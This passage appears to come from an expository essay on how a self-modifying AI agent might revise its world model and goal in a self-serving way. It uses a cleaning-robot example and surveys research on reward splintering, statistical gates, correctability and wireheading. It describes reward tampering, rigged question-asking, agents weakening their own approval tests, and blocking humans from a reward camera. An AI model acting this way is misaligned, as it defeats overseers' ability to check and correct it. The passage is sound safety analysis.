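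The robot could also keep searching until it found a convenient map, just as it could stop its model search at a convenient point. De Blanc suggests that programmers translate the utility function into a whole family of ontologies before they turn the agent on. That takes the choice of map away from the agent, but it covers only ontologies the programmers foresaw. He calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

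He mentions another approach, in which the programmer gives utilities for only some states and the agent extends them to the rest. To do this, the agent has to decide which features made the first states valuable.

### When features that went together come apart

According to *Reward splintering for AI design* (Armstrong, 2021), most labels, such as "happiness", describe a bundle of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, feel content and say in surveys that they are happy. Model splintering happens when a change of model separates such features and the label no longer clearly applies. It is called reward splintering when the agent's reward depends on that label.

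In Armstrong's formalism, a model consists of a set of features, a range of situations it covers, and a probability distribution over the features. A new model refines an old one if it covers every situation that the old one did and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, and a refinement of it adds the size of each gas's molecules. One can go from the new description back to the old by forgetting the added feature. If q is this forgetting map and R the old reward function, the reward carries over as

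R_new(s) = R(q(s))

This has the same form as de Blanc's fourth step, with q in place of φ. It is difficult to apply in situations the old model didn't cover, where there may be no old description to go back to and several simple rules may extend the old reward equally well.

Armstrong's main example is an AI system that talks to people, who then click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". In the training data, the reward depends only on the click. The system then adds features to its model.

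The system might first add to its world model whether the person arrived in a good mood. A good mood makes a happy click more likely, but gives the system no reason to doubt that the click is what earns the reward. Next, the system adds whether the person smiled. In the training data, smiles match happy clicks almost perfectly, so the reward might have been for either. So far the ambiguity makes no practical difference, since whatever increases one increases the other.

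Then the system meets people who smile and leave without filling in the survey, and bored people who click at random. The reward itself has now splintered, because the system has to choose between smiles and clicks and the training data give no basis for preferring either. Later learning can also repair a splintered reward. A system rewarded for satisfied users and for enforcing the law might find that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to decide cases where the two conflict.

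An agent's own actions can also separate features that previously occurred together. Armstrong describes a system that is rewarded for enforcing the law and cannot influence the law during training. If it later becomes powerful enough to change the law, it can make enforcement easy. He wants agents to be extra cautious about this kind of splintering. The cleaning robot does something similar when it shuts doors, since dirt and dirty footsteps went together only while the doors were open.

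Splitting a concept is mostly harmless when the agent uses the concept only to describe things, but it has consequences when the concept is part of a goal. Armstrong's example is people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. If an agent that promotes happiness decides that these people don't have "true happiness", it becomes free to sacrifice their happiness to its other aims.

### Measuring the disagreement

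An agent can detect reward splintering by listing reward functions that fit its labelled data and checking whether they recommend different plans. Armstrong gives each function Rᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is higher if the function is simple and close to the labels. Let V(R) be the expected value of the best plan for R. He then compares the value of maximising each function separately with the value of maximising their weighted mix, which amounts to

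Σ wᵢ · V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ)

The result is never negative. It is zero when one plan is best under every function on the list, and it grows as the functions diverge. When it passes some threshold, the agent knows that its reward has splintered.

The next table applies the measure to the robot, with equal weight on the two readings.

| Plan | Usual routes clean | Steps on clean floor | Average | Lower of the two |
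|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then clean | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Shut the doors | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

The best plans for the separate readings score 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.85. The best plan for the mix scores 0.75, so the disagreement is 0.10. Before the robot thought of shutting doors, the best plan on both readings was to wait and then clean, so the disagreement was zero. The measure therefore detects when a new option makes the choice of reading matter. However, it works only for readings on the list, so a robot that listed only the convenient one would measure no disagreement.

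Armstrong suggests two responses to splintering. The agent can be cautious and choose a plan that does reasonably well on every plausible reading. He mentions using a smoothed minimum for this, though the plain minimum in the last column already favours waiting and cleaning. The agent can also ask people for more labels, choosing questions that distinguish between reward functions that fit well but would be hard to maximise together. For example, the robot might ask whether a dirty room counts as clean when its door is shut.

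### When the agent can predict the answers

Asking works best when the agent doesn't know what people will say. Suppose the robot can ask either "Do you dislike stepping in dirt?" or "Should I clean the hall even if nobody is using it?" and expects a yes to both. A yes to the first would support the footstep reading, and a yes to the second would support the route reading, so the robot can choose its goal by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong writes that such an AI is "essentially choosing its own reward function" and getting people to approve it. This is rigged learning, which the third view is meant to rule out.

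Armstrong suggests that people label some questions as manipulative and others as honest, so the AI can learn to prefer honest ones. But a capable enough AI could predict how people would label its questions, and so influence what counts as manipulation. Armstrong accepts that people would then have nothing left to teach it, and that it would extend its reward by its own judgement, perhaps with some added caution. That is a large concession, because the agents that could do the most harm with a convenient reading are also the ones most able to predict the answers. A commenter on his post suggested that the part of the system that chooses the questions should not share the desires of the part that makes other decisions. This would remove the motive for slanting a question, if the two parts stay separate.

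Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that even asking the programmers may require a translation, because the agent has to find them in its new model. If its old model defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

People can also mislead an agent without meaning to, because they judge what they believe has happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling these beliefs and using them to interpret the feedback. In one of their examples, an AI writes code with a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect, and a wrong reward function fits all the feedback. Something similar would happen if the robot swept dirt under a rug and the family praised the clean floor. If it knew the family thought the dirt was gone, it should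 not conclude that they like dirt under rugs, but it couldn't learn from their praise how much they would mind.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. Because nobody knows exactly what people believe, they also study models that "cover" the true one, meaning models that can represent every combination of values and feedback the true one allows. A model covers the true one if a suitable linear translation connects the two ontologies. Each human concept must be a weighted sum of the AI's features, and the same weights must turn the AI's account of a person's beliefs into what that person really believes. If the covering model is also complete, the AI can work out the person's values from the feedback without knowing the true belief model. The theorems do not guarantee that a given system meets these conditions, and Lang and Forré describe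 their practical proposal for building such models as speculative.

### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that a concept in its model will have a counterpart in another agent's model. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between the two parts:

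P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that meets both conditions is natural. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

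The proof uses the fact that Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because once either is known, nothing about their connection is left to explain. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if she could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent, they share that information, so any latent that accounts for their whole connection must contain it.

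Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks far enough apart are nearly independent once the temperature is known. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about two such chunks and explains the connection between them must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if it has no variable for atoms. An agent with a goal about the temperature of such a gas could therefore keep that goal after adopting the quantum model, which partly addresses de Blanc's example.

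The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the result of one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other, and the theorem implies that the bias determines Carol's note to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose probability of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. Similarly, an old concept may translate almost perfectly overall and still be unclear in borderline cases, where an agent has the most room to choose a convenient reading.

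Natural latents do not always exist. If the kitchen gets dirty evenly, the robot can judge how dirty it is by looking at either half of the floor. If the dog always walks from the door to its bowl, one half may be filthy and the other spotless, so the robot can't infer the state of one half from the other. In that case, "the kitchen is dirty" is not a natural latent over the two halves, and C may have no single counterpart for it.

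The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but the robot is considering C because C predicts better than A. So the theorem can apply only to the parts of the flat that A already predicted well. It guarantees that a correct translation exists, but not that the robot will use it, and it doesn't determine how the robot should value situations that A gave no probability.

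Another theory allows for several connected concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains Sam Eisenstat's work on organising data to answer questions about it. Demski compares the organised data to a set of notebooks at an information desk. Clerks fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the pile small. It helps to put material that several subjects share, such as differential equations, in its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data nearly as efficiently as possible will end up with concepts that roughly correspond. But new concepts need not be definable in terms of the old ones. Goal translation can still work in that case, since it requires only that the old concepts be definable in terms of the new, but the new concepts may raise questions of value that the old goal did not cover.

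### Agreement on shared cases

The work on translation suggests a test for a revision, which is that the old and new models should agree on the value of every case that both can describe. Written out, that is

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

for every new state s with a clear old counterpart φ(s). The cases should include ones that have never happened. Model A can describe a dirty hall, and its goal gives no credit for one whether or not the door is shut. The footstep reading gives full credit for a dirty hall that nobody enters, so it fails the test, even though it fits the whole record.

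*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) places a similar condition on preferences. It assumes that a person's ranking of lotteries (gambles with known odds) stays the same when the person thinks of new acts.

The test cannot settle cases that only the new model can describe, so translating the goal to cover them requires a decision about what to value. With C, the robot can predict how much mud the dog carries in its coat, but the goal written for A concerns rooms, and A has no dog. The robot might count a muddy dog in the kitchen as dirt in the kitchen, or it might not. Both readings agree with A on every case that A can describe, and a robot that leaves out the dog has less to clean. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make diamonds, discovers neutrons, and then has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but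 has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities.

A more serious objection is that the test can block a correction. Suppose Armstrong's survey system began with a model that recorded only clicks and gave every happy click a value of 1. In its new model, some of those clicks came from bored people. The old model can describe these cases as happy clicks, so the test requires the system to keep giving them a value of 1. But the designers wanted happy people, and clicks were only a sign of happiness.

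One could loosen the test and require agreement only on average. The value of an old state t would then have to equal the average value of the new states it might correspond to:

U_old(t) = Σ P(s | t) · U_new(s)

If 3% of happy clicks came from bored people, a system that stopped valuing those clicks would give happy clicks an average value of 0.97, close enough to 1 to pass with a small tolerance. But the footstep reading also passes, because the robot's record contains no dirty hall with the door shut. The value of that case doesn't affect the average until the robot starts shutting doors.

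The strict test rejects both the correction and the trick, and the loose test accepts both. The correction brings the system closer to what its designers wanted and the trick takes the robot further away, but neither formula includes what the designers wanted. Checking for agreement on shared cases can therefore show where a translation has changed a value, but the agent needs other evidence to tell whether the change was an improvement.

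### Keeping the first ontology for good

An agent could try to avoid translating its goal by always evaluating outcomes in its original ontology. The simplest way to do this would be to allow only models written in that ontology. Arbital describes what could go wrong with a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to maximise diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

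The real universe follows quantum physics, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is that the universe contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees through its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Its actions are hard to predict, but it would have no reason to make real diamonds, because in effect it cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which do not exist.

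In a milder version of the proposal, the agent predicts with its best model and uses the first ontology only to assign value. The robot would predict the evening with C, translate the result into terms of rooms, and score it by the goal it had under A. This version passes the strict test automatically and stops the robot from gaining by shutting doors. But translating C's predictions requires a map like de Blanc's, which the robot could choose to suit itself. The robot would also have to ignore mud on the dog forever, and the survey system could never stop rewarding bored clicks.

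Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, because a new model does not change what kinds of observations the agent can make. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises this way, but such a goal gives the agent a reason to use a delusion box.

The first ontology is still useful as a record of what the goal originally meant. Armstrong recommends checking for splintering by comparing each new model directly with the model of the training situations, because a series of translations can hide an ambiguity that a direct comparison would reveal. Small errors also add up over a series. In de Blanc's corridor, translating old square 2 into the new ontology and back returns it to itself with probability 0.851, and a second round trip lowers this to about 0.74. An agent that keeps its first model and its labelled examples can start each translation from the original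 rather than the previous translation.

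## Fifth view: make every change pass a test the agent does not control

On the fifth view, someone fixes a test before the agent proposes a change, and the agent adopts a new model only if the model passes. Nobody needs to know the agent's motives, because a robot that proposes model B for its high forecast gets the same result as one that proposes B by mistake. The first four views all depend on something inside the agent, such as how it compares models or translates its goal, which an outsider may be unable to check.

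A self-serving proposal can therefore pass the test. If the robot proposes model C only because C forecasts a utility of 0.7, the revision is self-serving by the definition used here, even if C passes. But if passing requires greater accuracy, the robot still ends up with a more accurate model.

The Gödel machine requires a formal proof for each change, which is hard to find when the evidence is noisy. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement and limits the risk of error over the whole run. This guarantee is weaker because a harmful change can occasionally pass. A stricter limit on that risk means missing more real improvements.

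### Five kinds of self-modification

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that keeps changing its own learning system can still learn. They distinguish five kinds of change.

| Kind | What changes | Example for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The method of fitting a model to data | Taking smaller steps in training |
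| Representational | The family of models to choose from | Adding a variable for the day of the week |
| Architectural | The structure through which information flows | Tracking people and the dog in place of rooms |
| Substrate | The computer and its memory | Moving to a chip with less memory |
| Metacognitive | The rule for proposing and approving changes | Considering only changes to the kitchen part of the model |

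An architecture leaves many values unset, and each way of setting them gives a different model. These models form the architecture's family. Wang and colleagues show that an architecture affects learning guarantees only through its family, so two architectures that can express the same models have the same guarantees, however much their structures differ.

The other kinds of change can also be described in terms of families. A new training method picks a different member of the same family, and a new approval rule affects which families the agent will reach. A new computer usually makes no difference, unless its memory is too small. For example, an ordinary computer can learn where the cut-off lies in a rule of the form "yes from some whole number upwards", but a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot, because there are more possible cut-offs than states.

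### Capacity and learnability

The capacity of a family measures how many different patterns it can fit. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that members of the family can label with every possible combination of yes and no.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. Such lines can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points yes, no, yes, because that takes two crossings. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. Each extra degree allows one more crossing, so polynomials of degree d have VC dimension d + 1.

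Suppose the learner raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its score on the data it has. The fit never gets worse, because the simpler polynomials remain available. But by degree 9 the learner can match any labels on ten different points, even labels assigned by coin tosses, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh correctly.

The main theorem concerns every model the agent could ever reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. Call this collection G. The theorem is that

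G is learnable if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

"Learnable" here means that for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find, with that confidence, a model within that accuracy of the best in G, whatever process generates the examples. If the VC dimension is finite, enough data will bring the measured error of every model in G close to its true error at the same time. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples, G can label some larger set of points in every possible way, so the examples don't determine the labels of the remaining points.

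Limiting each family separately is not enough. A family containing one polynomial has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move through all such families can reach every polynomial.

The theorem applies a classical result to a new object and shows that a guarantee is lost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict far better than worst-case theory would suggest, so an agent with unlimited capacity may still learn well. They also prove that some agents will keep adding capacity until the guarantee is gone. That proof assumes the agent's utility function directly rewards capacity, which isn't true of an agent whose utility depends only on clean floors.

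### The two gates

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions, or gates. Someone sets aside held-out data, which the agent does not use to fit its models, and chooses a reference family with VC dimension at most K before looking at those data. The agent may adopt a new model only if

new error on held-out data ≤ old error on held-out data − (2ε + τ)

and the new model's whole family lies inside the reference family. Here τ is the required gain, and ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every model in the reference family at once, with high probability. The rule counts ε twice because the old model may have looked worse than it is and the new one better.

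Suppose the household enters rooms at random times and notes whether each is dirty. A model's error is the share of these visits it predicts wrongly. With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.02, the measured error must fall by at least 0.08. Model A's measured error is 0.20, and the other figures below are again invented.

| Proposed change | New measured error | Measured change | Possible true change | First gate |
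|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.35 | Up 0.15 | Up 0.09 to up 0.21 | Fails |
| A to D | 0.15 | Down 0.05 | Up 0.01 to down 0.11 | Fails |
| A to C | 0.11 | Down 0.09 | Down 0.03 to down 0.15 | Passes |

D is probably an improvement, but the data can't rule out that it is slightly worse. C passes, and the robot may adopt it if its family is within the limit. The forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 don't affect the outcome.

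The second gate fixes the value of ε. Up to a constant, ε is the square root of (K + log(1/δ)) / n, where n is the number of held-out cases and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many cases. For a finite list of N models, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), so the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of N. At 95% confidence, an ε of 0.03 takes about 2,800 cases for four models and about 9,700 for a million.

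Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so the number of accepted changes is at most

(starting error − lowest possible error) / τ

If the robot's true error starts at 0.20 and no model in the reference family can get below 0.05, the bound is 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5, so the robot can make at most seven changes. If it uses the same held-out data throughout, it can make at most two, because the measured error starts no higher than 0.23, cannot end below 0.02, and falls by at least 0.08 with each change. The robot would need fresh data or a smaller ε to make more.

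The rule is therefore so strict that no change can pass once the measured error is below 0.08. A robot with several small improvements would have to combine them into one proposal. The guarantee also compares the final model only with the best model in its own family, so the robot may end up with a mediocre architecture.

Someone also has to calculate the capacity of architectures that nobody has built yet. In practice, this means choosing a stand-in, such as a count of adjustable values, and proving that it limits the capacity of all the permitted architectures taken together. If the reference family leaves out C, the robot can never adopt C, however well C predicts. The choice of reference family plays much the same role here as the choice of description language in the first view, and the agent should not make either choice.

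### When the agent's own actions produce the data

The theorems assume that each case is an independent draw from one unchanging source. A robot's own experience does not meet this assumption. A robot acting on B rarely looks where B is wrong, so a test built from the places it visits would reveal few of B's mistakes.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose rewarding an agent for improvements to its world model, but measuring them on a sealed audit, a set of cases that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. If E is the model's prediction loss on the audit, the reward for each revision is

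r = E(before) − E(after)

These rewards add up to the first loss minus the last. If the loss goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and down to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3. Without the negative rewards, an agent could earn reward forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

With a finite audit, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true loss for any model the agent can reach. This bound doesn't grow with the number of revisions, but it becomes useless if the agent can reach models large enough to memorise the audit. It also fails if the agent earns its reward on data it selects. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, reward earned this way overstated the improvement by a factor of about forty.

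A sealed audit still has to resemble the world in which the agent acts. The robot can shut doors to keep rooms in the same state for days, which makes them easy to predict. Its model of how people and the dog spread dirt may then become less accurate without affecting its work. Or the audit may date from a time when the doors were open, and measure skill at a problem the robot no longer faces. Wang and colleagues leave changing and self-selected data to other statistical methods, each with its own assumptions.

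### Using the same test again

Many self-modifying systems keep a change whenever it raises their score on a small held-out set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset and keeps every result that looks good. It proposes treating each test as a bet instead. The system runs the old and new versions on the same cases and ignores ties. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

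That limit applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred worthless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. It also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the test cases. An agent that uses earlier test results to design its next proposal breaks this assumption, even if it never sees the cases.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, deal with this by telling the agent only which candidate passed, if any. The test data can then influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions, and one can count the possible lists. In round t, after p acceptances and with k candidates in each round, they allow each comparison an error probability of

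α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · kᵖ⁺¹ ]

where α is the error allowed for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. Suppose α is 5%, there are three candidates in each round, and half of each allowance goes to the decision itself. In the first round, a candidate that wins every case on which the two versions differ needs nine such wins. In the tenth round, after two acceptances, it needs 26.

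Wang and colleagues account for reuse differently. Their ε already covers every model in the reference family, so the agent may test any number of them, provided that nobody adjusts the capacity limit or the thresholds in response to the results. A stricter rule in their appendix calls for fresh data, or a special method for reuse, if the results influence the agent's proposals. That seems unnecessary for proposals inside the reference family, because the bound holds however the agent found the model. The method of Sun and colleagues needs no capacity limit, but it requires stronger evidence as the run goes on.

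### What a test of accuracy leaves out

Model C has the same measured error whether the robot translates "clean rooms" as clean routes or as clean footsteps. An accuracy test therefore can't detect the convenient translation of the goal that the fourth view is meant to exclude.

The test also can't detect flattering errors about things it doesn't cover, such as the dust behind the wardrobe. A version of C in which that dust vanishes by itself would pass whenever C does. An agent that searches for flattering models will tend to find the ones whose errors lie outside the test, while an agent without that motive would have no particular reason to look for them. This is a serious weakness in a view meant to make motives irrelevant.

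One could test how well the agent does its job instead. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, do this for agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. They also call their rule "Two-Gate", but the gates are different. A change must bring enough improvement on tasks the agent now fails, and must not alter its results much on tasks where it now succeeds. If Z is the share of tasks it fails, L the amount that improvement on them adds to the average score, and d the largest average change allowed on the rest, then

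gain in average score ≥ L − (1 − Z) · d

Suppose the robot fails at 20% of its tasks and a new model would fix 30% of those, so L is 0.06. If d is 0.05, the robot loses at most 0.04 on the other 80%, for a net gain of at least 0.02. The rule also subtracts allowances for measurement error. Although Cai and colleagues keep the language model fixed, the inequality would also hold for a change of architecture. It guards against a new model that handles the dog well but does badly in rooms the robot used to clean properly, a failure that an average error rate can hide.

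The rule uses the worst case for tasks that now succeed, so it stops allowing changes when the agent is nearly perfect. If every task either succeeds or fails and there is no measurement error, a robot with d at 0.05 can't change further once it fails less than about 4.8% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that uses the measured losses on those tasks instead, which allows some further progress. But they prove that, in the worst case, the number of trials needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they require fresh data after each accepted change, because the old records show which tasks the previous version failed and were already used in choosing its successor.

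A performance test includes the goal, but only as the score measures it. Cai and colleagues prove that if the score never differs from what the designers want by more than e, a measured gain of g guarantees a real gain of at least g − 2e. In the earlier example, shutting the doors scored 1.0 by footsteps and 0.2 by routes. If the designers meant routes and the test counts footsteps, e is at least 0.8. Since no gain can exceed 1, g − 2e is then always below zero, and passing the test doesn't guarantee any real improvement.

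### Staying correctable

If the test may contain such mistakes, people need to be able to correct the agent after it has passed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safety depends on this ability as much as on the agent's present behaviour. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted changes to itself, it can still take in new information from people and apply it generally.

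An agent can lose this ability without being hostile. Suppose the robot's model has a variable for whether someone is annoyed with it. Dropping the variable makes the model family smaller and leaves predictions of dirt as good as before, so a change that drops it can pass both of the 2025 gates. But the robot can then no longer represent what a complaint is about. Excess capacity can do similar damage. If a robot with a very flexible model is told not to sweep dirt under the hall rug, it may learn only that rule and sweep the dirt under the bedroom rug instead.

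The proposed remedy is a learnability floor, a further condition that rejects any change that leaves the agent too unresponsive to correction. One could measure responsiveness by giving a copy of the changed agent a fixed set of corrections and then checking its behaviour in new situations. Confirming that the agent still runs its update routine would not be enough, because the routine may run without changing anything that matters.

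The argument is mostly conceptual. In its one small experiment, extra training reduced the benefit of a correction by about 12%, but this was much smaller than the reported spread of the results. The second view gives better support for a floor, because an agent that judges changes by its present goal may have a reason to stop learning a new one. A floor reduces performance, which the paper accepts. A floor also needs to specify whose corrections count, since anyone who can correct the agent can also misdirect it.

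### Guarding the test

All of this fails if the agent can change the test. Agents that write their own tests have scored themselves nearly perfect while doing poorly at the real task, according to Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They also give a reason why more careful self-examination may not help. Consider everything the agent can observe when a change is harmless, and everything it can observe when the change is harmful. Let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any observable event. For any rule that uses only this evidence,

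chance of rejecting a harmless change + chance of accepting a harmful one ≥ 1 − TV

If TV is 0.2, the two chances add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4. An outside test helps only if it supplies evidence that separates the two cases better. Guo and colleagues use a hidden audit that returns only yes or no, and reject changes that score clearly worse than the current version. Their rule tolerates small losses, which can add up. With a tolerance of 5%, ten successive changes could lower the agent's score by 40%. Requiring a minimum gain, like τ, would prevent this.

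Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the integrity of the gates. If the agent may edit the rule that approves changes, it may have a reason to weaken that rule. The rule therefore needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. They suggest making the gates impossible to alter, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the same capacity limit. They do not claim to have solved this regress.

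Schmidhuber argues that these levels collapse into one in the Gödel machine, because each proof already covers the later rewrites. A statistical test doesn't cover them. Held-out data can show that C predicts better than A, but they can't show which models a rewritten gate will later accept. To find that out, someone would have to analyse the new gate itself, which is much harder than comparing two error rates.

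Outside enforcement seems the most practical of the three options. It ends the regress at a person or device that the agent can't alter, though the agent may still influence them. If the household collects the test data by walking through the flat, for example, the robot can tidy just ahead of them. Someone also has to revise the test from time to time. Data collected before the dog arrived don't include its dirt, so C would score little for tracking it. When the robot asks for a new test on these grounds, the household has to decide whether the old one is out of date or merely inconvenient for the robot.

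## Can the distinction be drawn from inside the agent?

The household has to know what makes a change self-serving before it can decide whether the robot wants a new test because the old one is out of date or because it is inconvenient. By the definition used so far, this depends on the agent's own reasons, so a complete record of the robot's reasoning would be enough to decide. Much of the work on reward tampering implies instead that whether an agent is cheating depends on what someone wanted from it, in which case the household would need more than that record.

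### One behaviour, two intentions

Wireheading is the usual name for seizing control of a reward signal instead of doing the task it stands for. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) concludes that whether behavior counts as wireheading depends on the goal. The paper describes an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the designers want him to press the button and go away, the same software behaving in the same way is doing exactly what they wanted.

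A commenter added that a heroin addict seems, to himself, to be getting what he wants. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to take the drug, and that he had done things he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them. So an agent can at least fall short of its own standards.

Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) bases its definition on what clear cases have in common. Armstrong says an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow channel intended to measure that goal, and the channel then fails to measure the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. In the paper's main example, an AI that controls the weather has the task of raising air pressure. It would be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, threatened the people who set its reward, or built a small dome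 around each of the world's barometers and pumped in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible way to do the task, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading because it would change the whole atmosphere.

The definition leaves no sharp boundary. The domes could grow and merge until a single dome enclosed the Earth, and by then the AI would have raised the planet's air pressure. Another commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be true, but unclear cases would still be possible, even if rare. The boundary also depends on how much the goal covers. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI raised its score by going in circles and hitting the same targets. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what the game contains. He would be more willing to call similar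 behavior wireheading in a game about running a whole city.

The robot's switch to model B fits the definition. The robot's forecast is a single number that should track the state of the whole flat, and under B it no longer does. This is a fault only because the family wants clean floors, and B would suit them if they wanted optimistic forecasts instead.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar point formally. In one of their grid worlds, two settings determine whether diamonds and rocks earn or lose points. The agent can flip either setting by standing on a tile, and visiting the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, as the designers intended. An agent that maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. This is tampering because the designers assumed that the agent would neither step on those tiles nor avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues call such assumptions intended conditions,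 and an agent tampers if it influences the reward function by violating one of them. Without these conditions, and without a label that identifies the tiles as the reward function, the same behaviour is simply a solution to the task. They conclude that tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose states the agent can see).

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still refers to intention when it defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing the objectives that rewards "are meant to incentivize".

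### Can an agent learn what its reward was for?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent trying to work out the intention from the rewards it receives can never tell the reward from what the reward is meant to signal. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

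Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Two explanations fit the agent's past rewards perfectly. The reward could equal the number on the box, or it could equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the explanation the designers hoped for, that reward equals the number on the box.

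The agent's revision is then legitimate, because its new model predicts its rewards better. But the new model also gives the agent a reason to show the camera a high number forever and keep people away from the camera. As with the delusion box, better evidence would not fix this, because the agent's beliefs are not biased.

The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses where most of them could fail.

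| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that someone has deliberately designed to plan otherwise |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended | Chess, where "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth |
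| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would secure its reward against interference | An agent sealed in with its operator until its last reward |
| It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | Agents not much more capable than people |

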